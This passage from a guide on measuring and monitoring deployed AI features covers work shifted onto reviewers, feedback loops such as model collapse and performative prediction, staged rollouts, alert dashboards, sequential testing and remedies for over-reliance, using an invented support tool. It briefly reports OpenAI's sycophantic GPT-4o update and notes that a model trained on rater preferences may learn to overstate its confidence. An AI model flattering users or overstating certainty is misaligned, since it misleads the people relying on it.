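The pattern also varies between sites. On a sister site for the blockchain platform Ethereum, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), but they didn't shift towards the topics where answers are hardest to get. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in comparable Reddit communities, and ruled out any larger than 3.4%. Perhaps people go to Reddit for other people's opinions as well as answers.

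### Work moved to reviewers and colleagues

Inside a company, the people who lose time to an AI feature are often those who receive its output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in ten months, when changes per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month.

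The researchers compared developers' output before and after they took up AI tools with their colleagues' output in the same months, and estimated that using AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI.

Total changes tripled because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

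| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 0.68/0.89). Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and fewer people were now reading the code. The study did not include data on service failures or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. The company may have removed reviews that were never worth the time, or it may face extra repairs and maintenance later.

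*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that the rate of human review was lower for AI-assisted changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. A company that finds such a gap should check who is submitting the unreviewed work before it changes the rules for everyone.

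AI-generated documents and emails can also create work for colleagues. In a survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The survey's question about time saved covered only each person's own tool, so the answers didn't account for these hours. Some of the material may not have come from AI, and people wrote bad documents before AI, so the extra time is probably less than 1.6 hours a week.

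In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 19% of respondents described AI moving work to the recipient. One objected to colleagues who send AI-generated text with a request to verify it: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Labelling text as AI-generated is honest, but the recipient still has to check it.

### A ledger of minutes

A team can detect work shifted to other people by adding up the minutes everyone spends on the task. Suppose the invented company shows drafts only on simple tickets, which saves agents 306 minutes per 100 tickets. The solved rate is 68% with drafts and 70% in the holdout group, so the tool narrowly avoids being switched off. The other changes come from this count of minutes.

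| Who (invented figures per 100 tickets) | What changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Write first replies faster | 306 saved |
| Experienced colleagues | Answer 6 fewer questions, 4 minutes each | 24 saved |
| Team leaders | Check 12 more replies, 5 minutes each | 60 spent |
| Agents | Answer 2 more repeat contacts, 15 minutes each | 30 spent |
| **Company in total** | | **240 saved** |
| Customers | 2 more write again, 20 minutes each | 40 spent |
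| **Everyone in total** | | **200 saved** |

The 150 agents with the tool handle 7,500 tickets a week, so a report on their writing time would show a saving of 383 hours. The company saves only 300. The tool is still worth having, but a manager who cut 383 hours of staff time would leave the team short-staffed.

The burden is also uneven. Together, team leaders spend 75 more hours a week on checking. If there are 20 of them, each loses almost four hours, while each agent gains about two and a half. Agents will probably praise the tool in a survey, but their team leaders may not.

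Averages can also hide delays. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in workflows, warns that average time savings overstate the benefit when errors create work elsewhere, and recommends reporting the full spread of times. For example, 11 checks of 2 minutes and one of 38 minutes average 5 minutes, but the long one holds up every reply waiting behind it.

The company can use samples instead of timing everything. For one week each quarter, team leaders can record how long their checks take, and the company can ask customers in a short survey how long it took them to write again. Customers' time belongs in a separate total because the company doesn't pay for it and so might otherwise ignore it.

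### When displacement is a gain

Losing an old behaviour is a gain if its only value was the answer it produced. The habit of copying earlier replies, for example, isn't worth protecting, because it probably spread outdated rules. Moving work to others can also be worthwhile. The team leaders' extra checks take 60 minutes per 100 tickets, and a wrong refund takes 54 minutes to correct, so the checks save time overall if they prevent more than about 1.1 wrong refunds per 100 tickets.

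Other displaced behaviours had a by-product that people relied on. A programmer who gets a correct answer from a chatbot in seconds is better off than one who waits for a stranger to reply; on the Ethereum site, the typical wait for a first answer had reached almost 13 hours by 2025. But a public answer also helped people who later had the same problem, and provided training data for later models (see the section on feedback loops).

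When support agents ask each other questions, new agents also learn who knows what, and experienced ones hear which problems keep coming up. The company could replace this learning with a weekly half-hour meeting, but a meeting for all 150 agents would take 75 hours, and the drop in questions saves only 30. A meeting for the 40 newest agents would take 20 hours and reach the people who have the most to learn from it.

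## Finding feedback loops

When programmers stop posting answers in public, later AI models have less human writing to learn from. This is a feedback loop: the output changes what people do, which changes the data that trains or tests the next version. The invented support tool could have a much shorter loop:

1. The tool drafts a reply that gives a customer 30 days to return a product, although the company has cut this to 14.
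2. The agent, who is used to good drafts, sends it unedited.
3. The company stores the reply as an example of an agent's work.
4. Engineers train the next version on the stored replies, and it repeats the mistake.

The stored replies can distort testing too. If the engineers score each new version by how closely its drafts match what agents sent, a version that gives the correct deadline will score lower for it. Ratings can also create a feedback loop, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

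Loops arise in different ways, and a product can have several at once.

| Kind of loop | How the data change | Possible case in the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from its own selection | The system records reactions only to what it chose to show | It offers agents five standard replies and never learns that a sixth works better |
| Performative prediction | Acting on a prediction changes the result | Agents hurry through tickets that the tool predicts will fail |
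| Learning from its own output | AI-written text becomes training text | Unedited drafts train the next version |
| Shifting human judgement | People start to judge as the AI does | Agents who see generous refunds all day start to offer them unprompted |

### Systems that learn only from what they show

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop by modelling software that sends a daily patrol to one of two neighbourhoods. The more crime the police have recorded in a neighbourhood, the more likely the software is to send the patrol there, and the patrol can discover crime only where it goes. If it finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the software eventually sends every patrol to the one with 11%.

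The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland. The area with more estimated crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100% in the simulation. Including crimes reported by residents, which police receive regardless of where they patrol, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

The amount of crime stayed constant in this model and only the records changed, so the remedy is to correct the records. If patrols spend 90% of their days in one area, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. With this correction, the simulated patrols settled close to the right shares. The analysis proves that such a loop can run away, but it doesn't measure what happened in any real city. It also assumes that patrols find crime in proportion to how much there is.

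Recommender systems, which suggest products or music, learn from clicks and purchases in a similar way. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated two years of choices based on the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They retrained eight recommenders every month and varied how often people followed the suggestions.

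On the Amazon data, most recommenders concentrated demand on fewer products. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products take nearly all the sales. For one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the suggestions to 0.95 when everybody always did. The effect was much smaller on the Last.fm data.

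After two years, individuals who followed more suggestions mostly had more varied histories than those who followed fewer, but everyone's choices became less varied over time. A team that compared the groups only at the end would have missed this decline. The researchers report the decline at every level of use they simulated, including zero, so the recommenders can't have caused all of it. Part of it must come from the model's assumption that people choosing on their own favour popular products and earlier purchases.

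*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found in a simulation that the feedback loop made users more alike, and that the users who benefited least had become the most alike. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies in which recommendations broadened individual choices while concentrating total demand, and others in which people's listening narrowed. A team therefore can't assume either result for its own product.

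### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts an applicant may not repay a loan may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to define a performative prediction, one that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Teams usually notice only that their data have drifted and respond by retraining the model.

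Retraining may lead to a stable point, where the model is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. In symbols, a model with settings *θ*\* is stable if

*θ*\* = arg min<sub>*θ*</sub> E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*\*).

Here *ℓ* is the prediction error, and *D*(*θ*\*) is the distribution of data that arises when people act on the model *θ*\*. Retraining a stable model on these data gives the same model.

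A stable point can still be a bad place to end up. Suppose the invented tool predicts how likely each customer is to write again, and agents put less effort into tickets that look hopeless. Without predictions, 20% of a certain group would write again. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real rate:

real rate = 20% + 0.5 × predicted rate.

The first version learns from old data and predicts 20%, which raises the real rate to 30%. The next version predicts 30%, which raises the rate to 35%. With further retraining, the prediction and the real rate converge at 20%/(1 − 0.5), or 40%. The predictions are then calibrated and retraining changes nothing, but twice as many customers write again as before the tool made predictions.

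A deliberately wrong model would have a lower error here. If the tool always predicted zero risk, only 20% of customers would write again, and the average squared error would be 0.20 instead of 0.24 at the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models and models with the lowest error are close together under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse. Low error doesn't guarantee a good result for people either, because a bank could make defaults very easy to predict by making them almost certain.

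Retraining doesn't always settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that it reaches a single stable point if the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the example, if each point of predicted risk added a full point to the real rate, the rate would keep rising until every customer in the group wrote again. These results are mathematical, so a team can use them to decide what to look for, but not to predict how strong the effect will be in its product.

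### Models that learn from their own output

Suppose one support reply in 1,000 concerns a lost gift card, and each version of a model trains only on 1,000 replies written by the version before. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no gift-card replies. If it contains none, the next version trains on no examples of the case, and no later version can recover it from the data.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this kind of decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its predecessor. When they kept none of the original text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the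 original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Other researchers objected that nobody deletes the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Replacing the stories with generated ones in each round increased the error, but adding generated stories to the originals did not. With pictures of faces, adding generated pictures slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

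Researchers still disagree about whether keeping the old data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that it only delays collapse, and that models may need fresh real data in every round. The dispute is partly about definitions. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. In one case, an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect future large models to lose some rare cases but not to decline catastrophically.

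AI-written training data doesn't always cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learns only from stable sources. The support team's risk therefore depends mainly on whether something outside the loop, such as the written refund rules, keeps correcting the data.

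Output can also become uniform without any retraining. Many AI products look up documents before they answer, and some of those documents may be AI-written. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into new articles, and included these among the pages for the next round. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the answers eventually became essentially the same every time. For a question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", every answer then named the same people.

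A single AI-written article was often enough to make a model's answers uniform. In one set of simulations, GPT-5.2 gave uniform answers to 3% of the questions at the start. This rose to 23% after one article replaced an original page, and to only 29% after every page was replaced. The models cited their own articles disproportionately often, and Druck and Smith found that the quality of the articles didn't explain this.

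The simulations exaggerate the risk in one respect, because they added no new human-written pages as they ran. Uniform answers also aren't necessarily wrong. But the result matters if the support tool looks up old replies while it drafts new ones, because pausing the retraining would still leave a feedback loop running.

### People who start to judge like the AI

In the loops described so far, people can pass on a machine's errors without changing their own opinions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people's opinions change too. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

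A new group of 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the AI. With the AI, they answered each set, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. Their initial answers to each set became steadily more biased.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65% |
| New group, before working with the AI | 49.9% |
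| New group, average while working with the AI | 56.3% |
| New group, last part of the session | 61.4% |

The participants couldn't have been copying the AI, because they gave these answers before they saw its choice. People who worked with other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no clear increase in bias. The effect was weaker when the researchers told participants that the AI was another person, so part of the effect came from how people regard AI.

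The AI exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with the same 3-point bias added, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it judged every set to be sad. This suggests that a team should worry most about tasks on which its own experts often disagree.

The same mechanism can help people. In another task, people estimated how many dots were moving to the right. An accurate AI reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they again answered first. People noticed the accurate AI's influence more than a biased AI's, although both had influenced them equally.

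The experiments were short, and nobody knows how long the bias lasts. Glickman and Sharot also stopped after one pass through the loop, without training a second AI on the new group's answers. The evidence for each step is good, but the experiments don't show that bias would keep growing.

### How a loop raises the support tool's error rate

Suppose the engineers retrain the support tool every month on the replies that agents sent. Each version makes fresh errors in 5% of its drafts, for example because a rule has changed, and also repeats the errors left in its training data. Agents correct some of the wrong drafts but send a share *a* of them unedited. (Planting errors in drafts is one way to measure *a*.) If *e* is this month's error rate, next month's is

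5% + *a* × *e*.

The error rate stops changing when *e* = 5% + *a* × *e*, which gives

*e* = 5% / (1 − *a*).

| Invented figures per 100 drafts, once the rate has settled | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 6.25 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts that agents correct | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong drafts that agents send | 1.25 | 5 |
| All drafts that agents send unedited | 95 | 95 |

When *a* is 0.5, the loop doubles the 5% rate of fresh errors to 10%, and four times as many errors reach customers as when *a* is 0.2. But the dashboard shows the same number of edits and the same acceptance rate in both cases, because the error rate settles only when agents remove as many errors each month as the new version adds, and it always adds 5 per 100 drafts.

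If *a* suddenly rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the dashboard would show corrections falling from 5 to about 3 per 100 drafts, and a manager might conclude that the drafts had improved. Over the next three months, corrections would climb back to 4.1, 4.5 and then 4.8 as errors built up in the training data.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each version trains only on the previous month's replies and repeats their errors at the same rate.
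- Fresh errors stay at 5% and don't overlap with inherited ones.
- Agents are equally likely to catch fresh and inherited errors, correct them fully, and never spoil a right draft.
- The share *a* stays the same.

The first assumption matters most. If the tool repeated only half of the errors in its training data, the error rate at *a* = 0.5 would settle at 6.7%. If every 10 errors in the data led to 12 in the drafts, the rate would settle at 12.5%. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain why a model might exaggerate patterns in its training data like this. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always picks the more likely label will call everyone a nurse. One that picks labels at random in the same proportions as its training data will keep the share of nurses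 at two-thirds.

Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far bias can grow when people continue to add data. If each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model, and training never adds more than *δ* to the bias in the data, the total added bias is at most

*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

This has the same form as the support team's formula, with the model's share of new data, *k*/(*m* + *k*), in place of *a*. If half of the new data come from the model, the total added bias is at most 2*δ*, twice what a single round of training can add. Fresh human work helps the support team in the same way. If a quarter of the training replies come from the holdout group, who work without drafts, and reviewers have removed any errors from those replies, the error rate at *a* = 0.5 settles at 8% instead of 10%.

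A loop can also improve the tool. If the tool learns general rules from agents' corrections, fresh errors may fall below 5%, which would make retraining worthwhile even though some old errors survive. The team has to measure which effect is stronger.

### Tests and defences

The most useful test is to withhold the AI's output from a random sample of cases. Suppose the support team hides the predicted risk that a customer will write again on 5% of tickets. If only 20% of those customers write again, compared with 40% elsewhere, showing agents the predictions is causing much of the repeat contact. Withholding drafts on random tickets also produces replies that the tool didn't write, which the engineers can use for training. But agents who use the tool every day may have picked up its style, so replies from a holdout group of agents who don't use it are a better source.

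For a system that ranks options, the slice should show some options at random and record how likely each one was to appear. Suppose agents choose one standard reply 90 of the 900 times it appears, and another 20 of the 100 times it appears. The first reply is chosen more often overall, but its rate is only 10%, compared with 20% for the second. A drawback of the random slice is that agents will see some poor suggestions.

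Random data can also show that a feedback loop is not the cause of a problem. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a simulation in which users became more alike with a recommender trained on randomly chosen items than with one trained on its own recommendations. Correcting for the loop in that setting would also have made users more alike.

Independent reviewers can find errors that the edit log misses. In the calculation above, the invented company's weekly audit of 400 unedited drafts would find about 5 wrong ones when *a* is 0.2 and 21 when *a* is 0.5. The reviewers should check replies against the written rules. Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that a reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the draft still isn't independent enough, because months with the tool may have changed what the reviewer thinks is right. So at least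 some reviewers should come from the holdout group.

Before launch, the company should label replies that began as AI drafts, and the label should also record whether an agent edited the draft. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google started adding hidden marks to its machine translations because it worried about training on them later. A company can easily label its own text when it creates it, but recognising other people's AI text afterwards is harder. Druck and Smith used an AI detector to estimate that 43% of the pages ChatGPT cited in their June 2026 sample were at least partly AI-written, up from 39% in January, but these detectors make mistakes.

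The engineers could use the labels to leave out all unedited drafts. This would stop unnoticed errors from returning, but it would also remove most examples of easy tickets, where the drafts are usually right. A better option is to keep only the unedited drafts that reviewers have checked and add replies from the holdout group for every type of ticket.

Comparing the current model with a frozen copy of the launch version helps to separate a feedback loop from changes in the outside world. Both versions draft replies to the same new tickets, and reviewers mark the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If only the current version has become worse, retraining is the likely cause. If both have become worse, the tickets have probably changed. The frozen version lacks rules introduced since launch, so the team should leave out tickets that depend on them. The comparison can't detect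 a performative prediction, because both versions are tested on tickets from customers whose behaviour has already changed.

The last check is to track how varied the output is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists warning signs that are easy to monitor, such as fewer distinct word sequences and worse performance on rare cases. Druck and Smith had each model answer the same question ten times, then counted the distinct words and calculated the share of answer pairs with the same meaning. The support team could run this test every month on a fixed set of old tickets.

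Less variety in replies isn't always bad. Two customers with the same refund problem should get the same answer, so the company might welcome more uniform replies about refunds. It should worry more if the tool starts answering unusual questions as if they were common ones, such as by sending the standard text for a lost parcel to someone who lost a gift card. Rare tickets hardly affect an overall average, so the team should keep a list of them and check each type separately.

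## Monitoring after launch and acting on the results

Errors in a feedback loop can take months to build up, and a ten-week launch experiment may end before they appear. The invented company therefore needs a monitoring routine that continues after the experiment and leads to a decision when something goes wrong.

### Releasing the tool in stages

In a staged release, a few people get the feature first, and more people get it only if certain conditions hold.

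| Stage (invented) | Agents with drafts | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 | 4 weeks | No reply that could seriously harm a customer |
| Launch experiment | 100 | 10 weeks | A two-point drop in the solved rate is ruled out, and all guardrails hold |
| General use | 150, with 50 in the holdout group | Open-ended | The dashboard's numbers stay within their thresholds |

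A pilot that finds no dangerous drafts is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Ten agents handle about 2,000 tickets in four weeks. Even if none of those drafts is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,000, because at that rate the pilot would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing. When no dangerous drafts are found, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of drafts checked. With 150 agents, that could be up to about 11 dangerous drafts a week. If the 50,000 tickets in the launch experiment also produce none, the limit falls to about one every two weeks.

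OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to all users within about a day. A slower release would have reached fewer people before the company noticed the problem. But the update had already done well in a small A/B test, so extra rollout stages would have helped only if someone had been measuring sycophancy.

Rolling back also takes time, as OpenAI found, so the support team should practise it before launch. The team needs one switch that restores the previous model and instructions, and another that turns off drafts. Neither switch corrects faulty replies already sent, so the team should also be able to find the customers who received them and remove those replies from the training data.

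### A dashboard with few numbers

The invented company's dashboard has five numbers, each with an action the company has already promised to take.

| Number | How often | Alert | Promised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved rate, compared with the holdout group | Weekly | Evidence of a two-point drop | Switch the drafts off and review them |
| Complaints per 1,000 conversations | Weekly | 12 | Switch off drafts for billing questions |
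| Share of sent drafts that are wrong | Weekly | Above 3% | Leave refund amounts blank |
| Share of planted errors that agents miss | Monthly | Above 30% | Train agents on the errors they missed |
| Score on test tickets without the tool | Quarterly | Down 10 points relative to the holdout group | One morning a week without drafts |

Figures such as editing time can stay in the logs until the team needs them to explain an alert. Putting them on the dashboard would encourage people to manage what is easy to count. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshops raised this problem. One participant also found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

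Each alert should go to a named person, who has one working day to check for a logging fault. After that, the promised action goes ahead unless the chief operating officer agrees to a delay. A reply that could seriously harm someone needs immediate action, whatever the dashboard shows.

### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose the tool has no effect on the solved rate, and the company tests for a drop every week with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. Testing five metrics every week would produce about 13 false alarms a year, and people who have investigated a dozen false alarms may ignore a real problem.

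If the company adds each week's data to a running total, retests the total every week, and stops at the first significant result, it still has roughly a 30% chance of a false alarm within the year.

A sequential test allows for repeated checks from the start. One version works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets every week that the tool has lowered the solved rate by two points. Each week's result multiplies her money by

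*L* = exp[*Δ*(*d* − *Δ*/2) / *s*²],

where *d* is the drop observed that week, *Δ* is the two-point drop she is betting on, and *s* is the standard deviation of the weekly gap due to chance. *L* measures how much more likely the result is with a two-point drop than with no drop.

If there is no drop, the bets are fair and her expected wealth stays at $1. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would make her expected wealth more than $1. If the company raises an alarm when she reaches $20, its chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, however often it checks.

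The company has about 7,500 tickets a week from agents with the tool and 2,500 from the holdout group. After it corrects for lasting differences between the agents, *s* is about 1.06 points. A week with an observed drop of two points multiplies the gambler's money by about 6, a one-point drop leaves it unchanged, and a week with no drop divides it by 6. Two consecutive two-point drops bring her to about $36, which sets off the alarm.

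| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait to detect a real two-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Any week significant at the 5% level | 93% | 1.7 weeks |
| Two such weeks in a row | 11% | 4.5 weeks |
| Any week significant at the 0.1% level (5% divided by 52) | 5% | 9 weeks |
| Sequential test | At most 5% | 2.5 weeks |

The last figure is for a drop that is there from the start. After ten weeks without a drop, the gambler has almost nothing left, so the test would be slow to detect a loss of skill that began in month nine. A CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control, avoids this by resetting her money to $1 whenever it falls below that. The company then can't cap the chance of ever having a false alarm, but if it raises the alarm when her money reaches $80, false alarms will be at least 80 weeks apart on average. It will typically detect a two-point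 drop in about three weeks, whenever the drop begins.

### Reviews and a written record

Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor, including whether dates or events should trigger it. An AI feature needs both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. The head of support can look at the dashboard every week and hold a longer review each quarter, when the skill test and the register of forecast effects are due. A new model, a new refund rule or a new group of users should trigger an extra review. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" after its GPT-4o update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle.

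The team should record each decision on the day it makes it. An entry could read:

> 14 June: Of 400 sent drafts, 22 were wrong (5.5%, above the 3% limit). The head of support decided that we will leave refund amounts blank from tomorrow. We expect the error rate to be below 3% by 13 July. The training manager disagrees and thinks new staff explain the rise.

The expected result matters most because the team can compare it with the actual result in July to see whether the remedy worked. If it didn't, the team can test the second explanation, which comes from the disagreement.

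### Looking beyond averages

The overall solved rate can hold steady while one group of customers gets much worse service. But if the company tests 20 groups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It should choose a few groups in advance, such as Polish tickets, billing tickets and tickets handled by new agents, and check any other surprising result against the next month's data. A month of Polish tickets is enough to reliably detect a drop of about 7 points, so the company would notice a fall from 70% to 50% but could miss a fall to 66%.

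Heavy users are worth checking separately because they are the most exposed to the feature's effects. The company could audit an extra sample from the 15 agents who send the most drafts and report only their combined error rate.

Free-text complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they don't reliably show how common a problem is. One participant in the NIST workshop warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. If three customers complain that a reply promised a refund they never got, the team should check its random sample of sent drafts to estimate how often replies make the same promise.

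**Reading conversations** is informative but intrusive, especially when people use a chatbot for personal problems. Anthropic's Clio tool is a compromise in which a language model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This gives customers more privacy but analysts less detail. For example, if the minimum is 25 conversations, analysts may never see a fault that affects 8 customers.

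Removing names is not enough to protect people, because times and other details can identify them. In a team of 150, the time of a message and the type of ticket may reveal which agent wrote it. Clio also can't establish what a person intended, so a team that wants to know why people ask for something still has to ask them.

### When testers should block a launch

Experienced testers sometimes object to a version that has done well in every test. Their judgement should carry the most weight when the metrics don't cover the problem they describe. For example, if a tester thinks the new drafts pressure customers into dropping complaints, and nobody has measured that, good results on speed and accuracy aren't evidence against the concern. But if the tester thinks the drafts are slower to edit, and they were faster in an experiment that timed 50,000 edits, the team should trust the experimental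 result.

OpenAI's tests had the same kind of gap before the GPT-4o update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for made-up answers and deception mainly to track progress.

Pausing an update also does less harm than pausing a first launch, because people keep the current version in the meantime. Suppose an update would save 20 hours of staff time a week and testers' warnings are right one time in five. A week's pause that lets the team find and fix the problem is worth it if the problem would waste more than 100 hours of staff time (20/0.2), the equivalent of about 111 wrong refunds.

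The case for blocking is even stronger if several testers reach the same view independently, or if the harm would be hard to reverse. A tester who can't give an example after a week of looking should normally drop the objection.

### When a number crosses its threshold

The promised action limits the damage, and the team then has to choose a lasting remedy.

| Choice | When it fits | In the invented support tool |
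|---|---|---|
| Roll back | The harm is serious, or nobody knows the cause | Restore last month's model |
| Narrow the feature | One kind of case causes most of the harm | Stop drafting replies about faulty products, where only 60% of drafts are right |
| Change the design | People miss errors that a different layout would expose | Make agents enter the refund amount themselves |
| Train users | People don't know where the tool is weak | Show agents real examples of the mistakes they miss most |
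| Revise the metric | The number moved for reasons unrelated to the tool | Lower the baseline after a help page takes over the easy questions |

Narrowing the feature is often the best first choice because it keeps most of the benefit and the team can do it quickly. Training users avoids changing the product, but it can shift the blame for a bad design onto them. More training won't help if agents already know that billing drafts are unreliable and send them anyway because forty customers are waiting.

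Revising the metric is sometimes right, but it is also the easiest way to avoid bad news. The company should lower the baseline only if the solved rate has fallen just as far in the holdout group.

Some rules make it harder to move the goalposts:

- The old threshold and its promised action stay in force until the company has approved a new one.
- Someone who doesn't run or build the tool approves the change.
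- The team applies the new metric to past months and lists which decisions it would have changed.
- The dashboard shows both versions for a quarter.

If the new metric would have reversed only the decisions that the team disliked, the approver should be suspicious.

### What reduces over-reliance

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from accepting wrong AI output, with mixed results. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 found that an intervention improved people's reliance on AI, 5 found a negative effect and 6 found no explicit effect. These counts are only a rough guide, because the examples listed as negative include circumstances such as a difficult task, not just interventions, and because the counts don't measure how large the effects were.

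**Making people answer first** is among the better-supported remedies. It is a form of "cognitive forcing", in which the interface makes people think before they accept an answer. According to the review, second opinions and explanations of an answer's logic also help.

If agents spend one minute per ticket deciding on an answer before seeing the draft, 7,500 tickets take an extra 125 hours a week, out of the 300 hours that the tool saves. At 54 minutes per wrong refund, the step would have to prevent 139 wrong refunds a week to save as much time as it takes. If the company requires the step only for the 300 tickets with the largest refunds, it takes 5 hours a week and has to prevent only six wrong refunds.

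People may also dislike designs that reduce over-reliance on AI. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A team that chose between those designs by satisfaction would have rejected the most effective ones.

**Added friction**, such as an extra click or a warning, can slow people down at important moments. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend it, but their paper doesn't test it. Frequent warnings may stop working. In Anthropic's planted-error test, people refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless requests. The support tool should therefore interrupt agents only in rare cases, such as when a draft promises an unusually large refund.

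**Expressed uncertainty** is among the interventions that Raees and Papangelis list as having no effect. Showing the AI's uncertainty has a good rationale, because people could then check the drafts most likely to be wrong, but it can only help if the stated confidence is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues note that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, so a model trained on such ratings may learn to overstate its confidence.

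**Explanations** are a popular remedy, but their results are disappointing. The review lists explanations that show similar examples or highlight influential features as having no effect. In some of the experiments described earlier, explanations reduced one kind of mistake but increased another. An explanation can make a wrong answer look better supported. For the support tool, a link to the exact refund rule is probably more useful than a paragraph about why the model chose an amount, because the agent can check the rule.

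**Hints instead of answers** suit people who are still learning. In the maths experiment, hints did no detectable harm to students' exam results. The company could show new agents the relevant rule for their first three months and let them write the reply. An experienced agent with a queue of customers would gain little from this.

A remedy can also cause under-reliance. The reviewed studies measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance (13 against 8), so some apparent successes may come from people accepting less of everything. Suppose the company puts a warning on all 10,000 weekly drafts:

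| Invented figures per week | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts sent | 7,200 of 9,000 | 5,400 of 9,000 |
| Wrong drafts sent | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |

The warning halves the number of wrong drafts sent. Even if each wrong draft takes 54 minutes to fix, this saves only 90 hours, while discarding 1,800 correct drafts wastes 180 hours, at 6 minutes each. The company should test any remedy on a random half of its agents and count both the wrong drafts they send and the correct ones they discard.

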